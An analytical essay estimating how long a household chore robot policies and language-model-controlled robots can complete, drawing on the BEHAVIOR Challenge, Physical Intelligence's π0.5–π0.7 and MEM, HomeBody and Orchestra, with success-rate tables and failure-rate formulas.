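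He and colleagues looked back over all their evaluations and kept the best result for each task, which raised full success to 55.2%. Keeping the best result for each individual scene raised it to 79.5%. They take this as a sign that the model can do far more than it does consistently. But luck could produce much the same number. A robot with a 41% chance of success in every scene would succeed at least once in 79% of them, given three independent tries. The scenes aren't equally hard and the team ran more than three evaluations, so this doesn't show that the gain was all luck. Either way, a task horizon depends only on the chance of success on a single attempt.

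### How the leading policies keep track of a long job

During a six-minute chore, a robot may see nearly the same image at two points that require different actions, which rarely happens in a ten-second task. A closed microwave looks much the same before and after the popcorn goes in. A policy that acts only on the current image may open the microwave again after the popcorn is in, or skip putting it in.

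The 2025 winners dealt with this by adding stage tracking to the VLA π0.5. They divided each demonstration into equal slices of time and trained the network to predict the current slice from its camera images. The predicted stage then became an input to the part of the network that chooses movements. They also replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each task, so the robot had no instruction to read. He and colleagues use the same idea and set the number of stages by

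$$K = \min\big(15,\ \max(5,\ \lceil \bar N/900 \rceil)\big)$$

where N̄ is the mean demonstration length in frames. At 30 frames a second, 900 frames last 30 seconds, so a six-minute task has 12 stages. A single wrong prediction could send the robot to the wrong part of the job, so the system keeps its last three predictions and lets them vote. It moves forward a stage if at least two of them name the next one, and usually goes back only if all three name the previous one.

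It isn't clear how much stage tracking helps. He and colleagues compared it with a plain clock that assumes the robot progresses at a constant rate. The full success rate was 26.9% with predicted stages and 25.2% with the clock, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) gives no better evidence, as the winners say they prioritised winning over rigorous tests of each component.

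Slices of equal time may also be the wrong way to divide a task. Larchenko and colleagues, two of whom were on the winning 2025 team, compared the slices with human labels for each step and found that on average only half the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step. For 2026 they replaced 1,093 time slices with 413 stages based on actual steps, such as opening the fridge. They also trained a single policy for all 100 tasks, and trained it for longer. Its Q-score on the original 50 tasks was 0.371, up from 0.260, but they changed too many things at once to tell which helped. A VLA alone no longer matched the leading entries, and their final entry finished ninth even with a language model handling some tasks.

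The runner-up replaced the VLA with a world action model built on the 16-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. At each step, the model receives the current camera view and two earlier ones, covering two seconds in total, and predicts about two seconds of future images together with the movements that would lead to them. The system generates five such predictions, averages the arm and base movements, and decides by majority vote whether to open or close each gripper. It carries out only part of the plan before receiving new camera views.

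Two seconds of images aren't enough to show how far along a chore is, so two separate networks estimate progress. One predicts the stage. The other uses eight head-camera images and 32 readings of the robot's joints, taken one second apart, to identify the current subtask and the objects involved. If the subtask is picking, placing, opening or closing, the system switches to an adapter, a set of extra network weights trained only on that skill.

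The team's tests suggest that specialisation accounts for much of the result:

| Version of the runner-up's system | Full-task success, public scenes |
|---|---|
| One policy for all 100 tasks | 21.3% |
| With 17 adapters, each for a group of five or six tasks | 26.9% |
| With the best settings for each task and adapters for four skills | 38.1% |
| Final system | 40.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because other settings and the simulator version also changed. But nearly half of the final success rate came after the team started fitting the system to particular tasks and skills. This worked because the robot always knew which of the 100 chores it was doing. A household robot with a fixed list of chores could do the same, but that approach wouldn't help with other chores.

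He and colleagues got substantially better results when they switched from π0.5 to the world action model, and the third-placed team also used a world action model. I wouldn't conclude from this that predicting images made the difference, because He and colleagues' new model was also several times larger, and they don't report a comparison of the two models at equal size and training.

### A language model at the controls

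Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, control the robot in 14 tasks. Astra first practised each task in a training scene, without changing the weights of any network. It could save the scene just before a difficult part, such as a grasp or a door, try that part, check which goal conditions held, and restore the scene to try again. When a part kept failing, it compared its own motion with two or three human demonstrations. It wrote down the commands that worked. The team then froze Astra's conversation and notes, and started each test attempt from a fresh copy of them.

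During the test, Astra could no longer save scenes or check goal conditions. It had three tools: one returned the camera images and joint readings, one gave the position of any point in the image, and one moved the robot. Astra wrote short programs that set a target, such as a gripper position, and a conventional controller moved the robot towards it in 30 steps a second.

Astra's average Q-score on the 14 tasks was 0.639, against 0.108 for the team's learned policy. After practising 27 tasks, the team chose ones where the policy was weak and where the agent had either done better in trials or there was little to lose by using it. The comparison shows that an agent can outperform the policy on chores the policy does badly, but not that it would do so on a typical chore. In training scenes where Astra hadn't practised, it succeeded at the first attempt in 8 of 17 cases. The team's whole submission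 scored 0.446, with 27.3% full success. Both figures come from the team's own tests, because the organisers ran the private test only for the highest-ranked entries. The submission included only 106 of the 140 planned agent attempts.

A typical attempt by the agent took about 38 minutes, 17 times as long as the simulated time, and cost tens of dollars in fees, compared with about 30 cents for the learned policy. None of Astra's thinking time counted towards the deadline.

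Another team, SenseNova, tested GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks, and He and colleagues summarise the results. Astra completed 37% within the official limit, using knowledge that the team had prepared from the demonstrations. It attempted each task only once, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Preparation and execution together used more than 70 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) and took more than 400 minutes per task. A teleoperator finishes such a chore in six minutes, though a robot that repeated the chore could reuse the preparation.

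A cheaper agent has done less well. *Robo Harness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without any robot training. The model marks points on the camera image, software tracks them in three dimensions, and the model then specifies how they should line up, for example that a fingertip should touch a handle. On the first ten tasks from 2025, with five attempts each, the agent's Q-score was 0.445, compared with 0.348 for the best VLA in the comparison, but only 11 of the 50 attempts met the whole goal. A person had also written a procedure for each task, which removed much of the planning. On the same ten tasks, the runner-up's world action model averaged 0.631 by my calculation, with a shorter time limit, so the result doesn't show that agents have overtaken trained policies.

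Language models can also supervise a policy instead of replacing it. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a coordinating model identifies what went wrong after a failure and writes a correction, such as lifting a part and aligning it before trying again. A trained adapter turns the correction into changes to the policy's movements. These corrections, together with other supporting agents, raised full success on the public scenes from 40.6% to 45.4%. Larchenko and colleagues tried something similar, with one language model monitoring the policy and Astra taking over for short recoveries, and found no gain that they could attribute to it.

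In a third approach, the agent writes a program during practice that later runs mostly by itself. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this beat the strongest earlier models on BEHAVIOR-1K by 38.3 points without any demonstrations of movements. The researchers ran this evaluation themselves, outside the challenge, so the result doesn't belong in the same ranking as the official scores. If the result holds up, the approach would remove much of the need to consult a language model during every attempt.

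### Does a longer chore fail more often?

A horizon only makes sense if success falls as tasks get longer. Qu and colleagues list the 2025 step limit for each of their ten tasks, which allows a rough test. Each limit is twice the mean demonstration, and the simulator runs at 30 steps a second, so dividing by 60 gives the demonstration length in seconds. Picking up trash, for example, has a limit of 10,535 steps, which makes its mean demonstration 176 seconds. The success rates below are from the runner-up's public tests in 2026, with 30 attempts per task:

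| Task | Mean demonstration | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a radio | 72 seconds | 67% |
| Picking up trash | 176 seconds | 100% |
| Hiding Easter eggs | 254 seconds | 17% |
| Rearranging kitchen furniture | 298 seconds | 33% |
| Setting mousetraps | 339 seconds | 83% |
| Canning meat | 395 seconds | 10% |
| Cleaning up plates and food | 457 seconds | 40% |
| Putting up Christmas decorations | 457 seconds | 0% |
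| Putting away Halloween decorations | 461 seconds | 47% |
| Picking up toys | 630 seconds | 0% |

Longer tasks tend to fail somewhat more often. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the tasks by length with their order by success, is −0.58, where −1 would mean that every longer task fails more often. With only ten tasks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 8% of the time. Without the two shortest tasks, the correlation weakens to −0.29.

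The exceptions are large. Three tasks with demonstration lengths within five seconds of each other have success rates of 40%, 0% and 47%. Setting mousetraps takes almost five times as long as turning on a radio, but the robot does it more reliably. Qu and colleagues found the same reversal with a completely different system, which scored 0.83 on the mousetraps and 0.40 on the radio. This suggests that the radio task is hard for its length and that the reversal isn't specific to one policy.

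Fitting the logistic curve to these ten tasks gives a 50% horizon of 3.8 minutes of demonstration time, with a *β* of 1.5. But once I allow for how much tasks of similar length differ, *β* could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3.5. If *β* were zero, task length would have no effect on success and there would be no horizon. So these ten points are too scattered to support a fitted horizon.

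The same spread appears across all 100 tasks. By my count, the runner-up's system succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on 16 tasks and in at most 20% on about 35. It made microwave popcorn in 29 of 30 attempts. It failed all 30 attempts on eight tasks, including making a pizza.

The popcorn task is short. The 2025 winners divided it into five stages, the minimum, so if they used the 30-second rule above, the mean demonstration lasts at most two and a half minutes. But the radio task is even shorter, and the robot fails it a third of the time. Success rates on other kitchen tasks vary just as much. The robot cooked hot dogs in 87% of attempts, a frozen pie in 73% and bacon in 17%, and it froze pies in 10%.

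Precision explains some of the difference. The robot attached a camera to a tripod in only 2 of 30 attempts. Larchenko and colleagues point out that such a task requires one very exact movement and gives no credit for a part that is almost attached. They also reviewed their learned policy's failures on ten tasks and attributed about 32 to clumsy movements, mostly in picking up or placing objects, and about 7 to doing steps in the wrong order. Longer chores require more dexterity because they have more objects to pick up, but a robot can fail a chore of any length because of one awkward object.

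### A rough horizon for the whole set

We can still treat the 100 tasks as one average task, as we did with LIBERO in the last section. Unlike with LIBERO, the assumed slope hardly affects the estimate, because the best success rates here are close to 50%.

| System, private test | Success | Mean demonstration | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 12.4% | 397 seconds | 56 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
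| 2026 runner-up | 41.2% | 352 seconds | 4.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| 2026 winner | 48.2% | 352 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 5.7 minutes |

The 2025 winner's estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope, so the apparent growth over the year could be anywhere from about twofold to sixfold. The runner-up's results on the old and new tasks provide one check on the 2026 figures. With 38.1% success at 397 seconds and 43.8% at 306 seconds, the formula gives a *β* of 0.9 and a horizon of 3.9 minutes. This is close to the 4.1 minutes in the table, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because any method that starts from about 40% success on tasks of five or six minutes will put the horizon a little below that length.

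The horizon also depends on which average of the task lengths we use. The challenge reports an ordinary mean, which a few long tasks can raise. For the ten tasks above, the ordinary mean is 354 seconds and the geometric mean is 308. If the other 90 tasks are similar, using the geometric mean would shorten every estimate by about an eighth.

A bigger problem is that all these times were measured by teleoperation. If people are three to six times faster with their bare hands, the 2026 winner's horizon of about five and a half minutes becomes roughly one to two minutes of human time. The three-to-six estimate comes mainly from tabletop tasks. Here the operator also has to drive a wheeled robot between rooms and control its torso, so the gap may be larger. Turning on the radio takes 72 seconds by teleoperation, and I'd guess a person in the same room would need about ten.

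The runner-up's results give some evidence that the human demonstrations are slower than they need to be. The team compared times on 60 tasks, counting only successful attempts. The mean human demonstration took 313 seconds, while the robot took 211 seconds when the team's software sped up its movements within its joint limits. If a policy trained on the demonstrations can finish in about a third less time with the same body, a good part of the demonstration time reflects how cautiously people drive the robot rather than the work the chore requires.

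## How long a task can real robots finish?

In 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, reported that its robots could work for up to fifteen minutes on a single connected job, such as cleaning a kitchen. I estimate a person would need two and a half to five minutes for the same work. By the same conversion, the average chore in the BEHAVIOR Challenge would take a person one to two minutes, so the longest jobs on real robots are at least as long as those in simulation.

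It is harder to say how often real robots finish long tasks, because developers run most of the tests themselves, on their own robots, and often report the share of steps completed instead of the share of tasks finished.

### Unfamiliar homes and borrowed tasks

Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in April 2025 as a model with "open-world generalization", meaning that it should work in places that were not in its training data. Using π0.5, a wheeled robot with arms tidied up in unfamiliar homes.

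π0.5 makes decisions at two speeds. Every so often it chooses the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and in between it chooses movements many times a second. Physical Intelligence kept this design in its later models. It helps with long jobs because an instruction like "clean the kitchen" doesn't tell the robot what to do with its arms in the next second. But π0.5 acted on what its cameras showed at that moment, with no record of what it had already done.

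Physical Intelligence's next test used tasks that someone else had chosen. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 challenges for humanoid robots, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he expected robots to need years, but the company completed 11 of the 15 within months.

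Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the attempt. The robots completed three of the five gold tasks, which were going through a self-closing door, turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. They also turned a sock inside out and made a peanut butter sandwich. Hardware limits kept them from completing the other two gold tasks. One was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The other was to peel an orange, which the robot could do only with a metal tool, against the rules.

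The robots finished 52% of their attempts on average, with average progress of 72%. These averages cover the tasks the company tried. Its page shows eleven, including the orange peeled with a tool, which the company doesn't count as a success. If the 52% covers all eleven and the other four tasks count as failures, the average over Holson's full list is about 38%.

The company trained the robots on each of these tasks before testing them. It collected training data for each task, usually less than nine hours, and fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the successor to π0.5. A comparison model that started from an ordinary vision-language model, without the earlier robot training, finished none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. So general robot training made new tasks much easier to learn, but someone still had to demonstrate each task for hours.

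At 52% success, the formula puts the 50% horizon almost exactly at the length of a typical task, whatever the slope. I'd guess that a person takes a few seconds to turn a key, two or three minutes to make the sandwich, and somewhere in between for most of the other tasks. That would put the horizon at about half a minute to a minute of human time, for tasks that the robot has trained on.

### A memory for longer jobs

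Most VLAs keep no record of which surfaces they have wiped or whether they left the fridge open. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) among the leading models that act on the current observation alone. Feeding in every earlier image is impractical because several cameras produce far too many images in fifteen minutes for a network that has to respond within a fraction of a second.

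MEM, which stands for Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, keeps two records instead. One is a short stretch of recent video, and the other is a written note about the job so far. Two linked policies use them:

$$\pi_{\text{HL}}(l',\, m' \mid o,\, m,\, g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\text{LL}}(a \mid o_{\text{recent}},\, l',\, g)$$

The high-level policy, on the left, receives the current observation *o*, the existing note *m* and the job *g*. It produces the next subtask *l′* and a revised note *m′*. The low-level policy, on the right, receives the recent observations, that subtask and the job, but not the note, and produces the movements *a*.

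Suppose the note records that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter. When the robot picks up a bowl, the policy adds this to the note. The policy can also shorten the note later. After the robot puts away a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl, the note needs to record only that three bowls are in the top right cabinet. To create training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of subtasks from each recorded run, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarise whatever mattered for the rest of the job.

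The video record holds details that words leave out, such as the height at which the gripper just missed a chopstick. To limit computation, the image network compares patches within each frame, and in every fourth layer it also compares each patch with the patch in the same position in earlier frames. For *K* frames of *n* patches, this takes about *Kn*² + *nK*² operations, while comparing every patch with every other across all frames would take about *n*²*K*², or roughly *K* times as many when *n* is much larger than *K*. The network then discards the patches from earlier frames, so the rest of the model receives no more data than it would from a single moment. The researchers first trained it on six frames taken one second apart, and later extended the record to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds.

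They added MEM to π0.6 and tested it on three long jobs:

- Setting up a recipe means fetching six or seven things, such as potatoes and milk from the fridge and a masher from a drawer, and closing whatever the robot opened. The training data covered 42 recipes. The tests used five of them, in kitchens and with objects that the robot had not encountered.
- Cleaning a kitchen has about eight subtasks, including wiping and drying the counter, putting food in the fridge and washing dishes with soap.
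- Making a grilled cheese sandwich means assembling it, cooking each side for between 30 seconds and three minutes, flipping it and putting it on a plate.

Without memory, π0.6 struggled with the recipe and kitchen tasks. Removing either half of the memory also hurt performance. Without the video, the robot might lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and keep washing it indefinitely. Without the notes, it could lose its place in the recipe or leave doors open.

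A version whose notes were just a list of every subtask it had chosen also did significantly worse. Human demonstrators usually pick up a bowl on the first try, so "pick up bowl" appears once in a training record. A robot that misses three times writes it four times, and the policy has to work from a record unlike any it trained on. MEM's summary stays the same until the robot has the bowl.

Some shorter tests measured how much worse a robot does without memory. In one, a person hid an object in one of four drawers while the robot watched. Without memory, π0.6 chose the right drawer 25% of the time, the same as guessing. In another, the robot had to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans in a grinder, and π0.6 was right about whether to add another scoop only half the time, which is also no better than chance. More limited forms of memory weren't enough for every test. A robot that remembered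 only its own joint positions could count scoops but couldn't recall which drawer held the object. MEM did well on all of these tests, and it matched the original π0.6 on folding and other dexterous tasks that need no memory.

The video also helped the robot change its approach after a mistake. Torne and colleagues tested this on a fridge that didn't show which side its door opened on, and counted a success only if the robot opened it within four grasps. A robot without memory tended to pull the same side again, while the version with memory could try the other side after being trained on examples of failed attempts followed by human corrections.

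These results are good evidence that memory matters for long jobs. The success rates are much less certain, because each policy had only ten attempts at each task or recipe. Testing is slow: ten fifteen-minute attempts take two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the kitchen, and the researchers compared five versions of the policy. If a robot succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. At a *β* of 1, that puts the horizon anywhere from about a third of the task's length to about three times that length.

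The scores for the long jobs are also partial credit, with a point for each completed step, but they do set limits on full-task success. If a job has *n* steps and the average progress is *p̄*, the full-task success rate *F* must satisfy

$$1 - n(1-\bar p) \;\le\; F \;\le\; \bar p$$

The lower limit holds because every unfinished attempt misses at least one of the *n* points. A hypothetical robot that averages 90% progress on an eight-step kitchen task might finish the task in anywhere from 20% to 90% of its attempts. If *β* is 1, the robot's horizon could be anywhere from a quarter of the task's length to nine times that length.

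### From fifteen robot minutes to human minutes

The longest of these jobs take the robot about fifteen minutes. Torne and colleagues didn't time people doing the same chores by hand, so converting to human time requires assuming how much slower the robot is than a person.

The earlier comparisons found that teleoperation takes about three to six times as long as bare-handed work. If the robot moves at roughly the speed of its demonstrations, a fifteen-minute job takes a person

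$$\frac{15}{6} = 2.5 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{15}{3} = 5 \text{ minutes.}$$

The example kitchen job gives a rough check. The robot has to wipe and dry a counter, throw away the towels, put mustard in the fridge, move some dishes to a cabinet, and wash two plates and put them in a rack. I expect someone who knew the kitchen would need three or four minutes.

The next step is to allow for the success rate. This table shows the 50% horizon that a fifteen-minute job would imply at a *β* of 1, for three hypothetical rates of full success:

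| Assumed slowdown | Human time | Horizon at 30% success | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 70% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 3 times | 5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 6 times | 2.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 10 times | 1.5 minutes | 39 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The first row treats robot time as human time, for comparison. If the robot finished half of its fifteen-minute jobs, I would put its 50% horizon at two and a half to five minutes of human time. Its 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, or about 40 to 75 seconds. The 80% horizon would matter more to someone who wants a robot to clean up unsupervised.

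Cooking complicates the conversion to human time because bread doesn't brown any faster for a skilled cook. Suppose the robot takes ten minutes to make the grilled cheese, including four spent waiting for the two sides to cook. A person could do the other six minutes of work in one or two but would still have to wait four, so would need five or six minutes in total. Dividing all ten minutes by the slowdown would give 1.7 to 3.3 minutes, which is too low because it shortens the waiting as well. But the robot deserves little credit for waiting, when it only has to keep track of time. For a horizon that represents human labour, I would count only the one or two minutes of handling and treat the timing as a separate memory test.

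### New appliances and a new robot

Fine-tuning for every chore would be impractical in a home. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, works without it. The model has about 5 billion parameters and includes MEM's video memory. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) trained it on good demonstrations, poor ones and robots' own attempts, and labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies the top quality score and no mistakes. A separate image model can also generate pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current subtask.

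The prompts give a rare indication of how long the robots take. An example for peeling vegetables specifies 8,000 steps. Most of the company's robots receive 50 commands a second, so if a step is one command, the job takes 160 seconds. The scored version of the task covers one fruit or vegetable and includes clearing the scraps into the bin. I'd guess that a person would need 40 to 60 seconds, so the robot takes about three or four times as long. That is within the range I assumed for the kitchen, even though the researchers ask for a fast run by setting the requested length so that only 15% of the task's recordings are shorter.

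π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has no data for them, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time. With a *β* of 1, the formula converts those lower rates to a horizon of 1.5 to 4 times the length of the task. But several of the new tasks are very short. Pressing the plunger of a French press takes a person about three seconds, so success at these rates would imply a horizon of only about 5 to 12 seconds.

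The researchers also tested π0.7 on 14 longer scenarios, each with three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, but the score is the share of instructions followed, not the share of scenarios completed. If the scenarios contain about 60 instructions in total, a robot that misses one in ten will miss six, which could leave as many as six of the 14 scenarios incomplete.

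New appliances were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Under METR's convention, coaching is help, so a coached success can't count towards the horizon. The researchers then trained a high-level policy on the coaching instructions, and it roughly matched the coached results without a person giving instructions. This counts as unaided work, but the task was no longer new because people had already taught it to the robot several times.

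The appliance tasks took the robot up to five minutes. A person can put a sweet potato in an air fryer in perhaps ten seconds, so even if the robot needed only one minute, it would take six times as long. The slowdown may well be larger for unfamiliar tasks than for practised ones.

It is also hard to know how new a task is. After a long search, the company found two recordings, made in a home, of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related examples in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues say they can't always tell which tasks appear in some form in the training data. They did exclude the robots' own runs at the generalisation tests from that data.

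One experiment compared the π0.7 policy with human teleoperators at folding a T-shirt that lay flat on a table, using the same two large industrial arms. π0.7 had learned to fold laundry from smaller robots and had no laundry data for these arms. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had folded shirts with the smaller robots but never with these arms, each made three attempts without practice.

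| | Full success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Experienced teleoperators, first attempts | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The human figure has a small error somewhere, because it falls between 24 successes in 30 attempts (80.0%) and 25 (83.3%). The small sample adds more uncertainty, since 80% in 30 attempts has a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. Still, these operators averaged 375 hours of experience and failed about one time in five, so the heavy arms and imprecise grippers probably caused some of the policy's failures too. Operators who had practised on the new arms would presumably have done better.

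### When someone else runs the test

Every success rate so far in this section comes from Physical Intelligence. A developer can get flattering results without cheating, because it chooses the tasks and rooms, knows which wording works best, and has technicians to maintain the robots. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, one team's own tests gave a much higher success rate than the official tests.

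The company's own results also suggest that success depends on who chooses the tasks:

| Test | Full success |
|---|---|
| π0.7, tasks in its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, new tasks or new combinations of task and robot | 60% to 80% |
| Fine-tuned π0.6, tasks from Holson's list | 52% |

These rows differ in more than the choice of tasks. The model in the last row is older, and Holson picked the chores because they are difficult for robots. The robots in that row had training data for every task, which should have made success easier, but they still did worse than the newer model did on tasks with no training data. In homes, households will choose the chores rather than developers, so I expect early results there to be nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

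Outside groups can test published models independently. Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes one such test, by a university group that had no part in building the model. The group used π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 fine-tuned for a common research setup with one Franka arm, a side camera and a wrist camera. They were largely impressed. The model ran without camera calibration or any tuning for their workspace, and they tried it on requests such as folding a newspaper. This is useful evidence that the model can work on robots other than its maker's. But a single fixed arm can't walk to the fridge or clean a kitchen, so this test can't confirm or refute the claims about fifteen-minute jobs.

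Two larger projects organise independent tests on physical robots. In RoboArena, evaluators at several institutions compare policies in pairs without knowing which is which. This protects well against bias, but it produces a ranking, and a policy can win most of its comparisons while failing most of its tasks if its rivals fail even more. RoboChallenge's Table30 has 30 tabletop tasks, and the organisers provide the robots. Its results are easier to convert into a horizon because success rates on the same tasks are comparable. Someone would still have to time people on all 30 tasks, and a job at one table will rarely involve as many separate steps as one in a kitchen.

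The most informative test of a task horizon would combine these designs. An outside group would choose connected household jobs that take a person one to twenty minutes, time several adults doing them by hand, and run each policy perhaps thirty times per job in homes the developer had never visited. At an average of fifteen robot minutes per attempt, ten jobs would take 75 hours of robot time for each policy, plus resets. That is a lot of time but feasible, since a company that collects nine hours of demonstrations for a single task already spends time on this scale.

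### A language model in charge of a humanoid

The language model Astra, which controlled a simulated robot in Larchenko and colleagues' entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, has also directed a real one. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected Astra to a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. HomeBody omits the VLA that most humanoid systems place between the language model that plans and the controller that moves the body. Astra instead chooses directly from a small library of skills: picking up objects, placing them, opening a drawer, taking something out of a drawer and walking to a location.

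The robot first explores the room while Astra decides where it goes. It records video, depth images and laser scans, and Astra uses them to build a copy of the room in a simulator. This copy and the saved images serve as the robot's memory of things out of view. When a person gives an instruction, Astra picks a skill and a target, receives a report of what happened, and decides what to do next. The skills can also retry on their own after an error.

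Huh and colleagues show the robot doing two jobs in a kitchen that was new to it and absent from its training data. In the first, it gathered bags of coffee in the middle of the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and orange juice cartons. In the second, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The robot used its saved images to identify the drawer that held the medicine, opened it with its right hand, gave the person the medicine, and threw out a carton with its left.

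The project page presents these two jobs as demonstrations, without a success rate. They show that the combination can work, even though the second request didn't say where the medicine was. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, using the usual 95% interval. So HomeBody doesn't provide a horizon, even for these two jobs.

The videos give some idea of speed. Most clips of single skills run at 1.25 times real speed. A person can take something out of an open drawer in about two seconds. The clip of the robot doing this runs at 14 times real speed and then at 4 times, so ten seconds of the faster footage show more than two minutes of work.

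HomeBody and MEM allow longer jobs in different ways. In HomeBody, a general model that already plans well could link many steps, but every step has to come from a short list of skills, none of which can wash a plate or fold a shirt. MEM's robots can do both, after training on large amounts of robot data. Huh and colleagues designed HomeBody's skill library so that others can add to it, and Astra could in principle call a VLA as one of the skills.

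## Why does success fall as the sequence gets longer?

The simplest explanation is that every extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose a job has *n* steps, the robot completes each with probability *p*, and no step affects the others. The robot then finishes the job with probability

$$P(\text{finish}) = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps finishes 60% of ten-step jobs and 36% of twenty-step jobs. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 13.5 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95). If it succeeds at 99% of its steps, its success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps. Cutting the failure rate per step to a fifth therefore lets the robot do jobs about five times as long with the same success rate.

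### From steps to seconds

Task horizons are in units of time, so we need a continuous version of the same model. Divide a job of length *t* into short slices of length Δ, and let the robot fail in each slice with probability λΔ. The job has *t*/Δ slices, and as they get shorter the chance of getting through all of them approaches an exponential:

$$(1-\lambda\Delta)^{t/\Delta} \;\to\; e^{-\lambda t}$$

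Here λ is a constant failure rate, such as 0.1 failures per minute of work. Success reaches one half at *h* = ln 2/λ, which is the 50% horizon. The longest job that the robot completes at some other success rate *q* is

$$t_q = h\,\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}$$

For a 50% horizon of six minutes, this formula and the logistic curve from METR's method give:

| Required success | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 2 |
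|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 1.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 55 seconds | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 36 seconds |

The 2026 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge had a 50% horizon of nearly six minutes, measured in teleoperation time. If it failed at a constant rate, its 99% horizon would be only about five seconds. A person could do the same work by hand in one or two seconds, which is roughly enough time to pick up one object.

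If the failure rate is constant, the success curve is about as steep around the 50% point as a logistic curve with a *β* of 1.4. The ten BEHAVIOR chores gave a *β* of 1.5, which is compatible with a constant rate but too uncertain to confirm it. A constant rate also predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The ratio is larger for software agents, perhaps because tasks of the same length range from easy to hard.

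### Retries and mistakes that can't be undone

In this model the first failure ends the job, but a robot that misses a cup can usually reach for it again. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *a* and the robot gets up to *r* attempts, it completes the step with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*r*. A robot that succeeds on 70% of attempts finishes only 3% of ten-step jobs without retries. With up to two attempts per step it finishes 39%, and with up to three it finishes 76%.

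Other mistakes are final, such as dropping an egg. If a fraction *u* of failed attempts are final, a robot with unlimited retries completes the step with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+u(1-a)}$$

If *a* is 70% and one failure in five is final, the chance of success is 92% per step and 44% over ten steps. More retries can't raise either figure. For a robot that retries freely, λ should therefore include only the mistakes it can't undo or doesn't notice.

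### A test of the multiplication model

The real-robot trials in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) come close to the model's assumptions, because one failed subtask ended the run. In the system tested, Orchestra, a language model splits an instruction into subtasks, a policy based on π0.5 carries them out, and a separate network judges when each is complete.

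A two-armed robot attempted four jobs: preparing breakfast (four subtasks), putting fruit in a bowl (three), arranging numbers in order (three) and putting things in a bin (five). It tried each job 20 times with the ordinary π0.5 policy and 20 times with an adapted version that also received recent camera frames and the locations of the relevant objects.

The study's subtask success rate, or SSR, is the share of attempted subtasks that succeed. Subtasks that the robot never reached don't count, so the SSR is a direct estimate of *p*. If the steps are independent, the average sequence length should be

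$$E[L] = p + p^2 + \dots + p^n = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{1-p}$$

Applying this formula to each job length, with the mean SSR as *p*, and averaging the four results gives the predictions below.

| | Ordinary π0.5 | Adapted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SSR | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| Predicted average length | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Observed average length | 2.20 | 2.75 |

The robots got 16% to 20% further than predicted, but that doesn't mean one success made the next more likely. Some of the gap probably comes from averaging different jobs. In the formula, sequence length rises more steeply as SSR increases, so one easy job and one hard job give a longer average sequence than two middling jobs with the same mean SSR.

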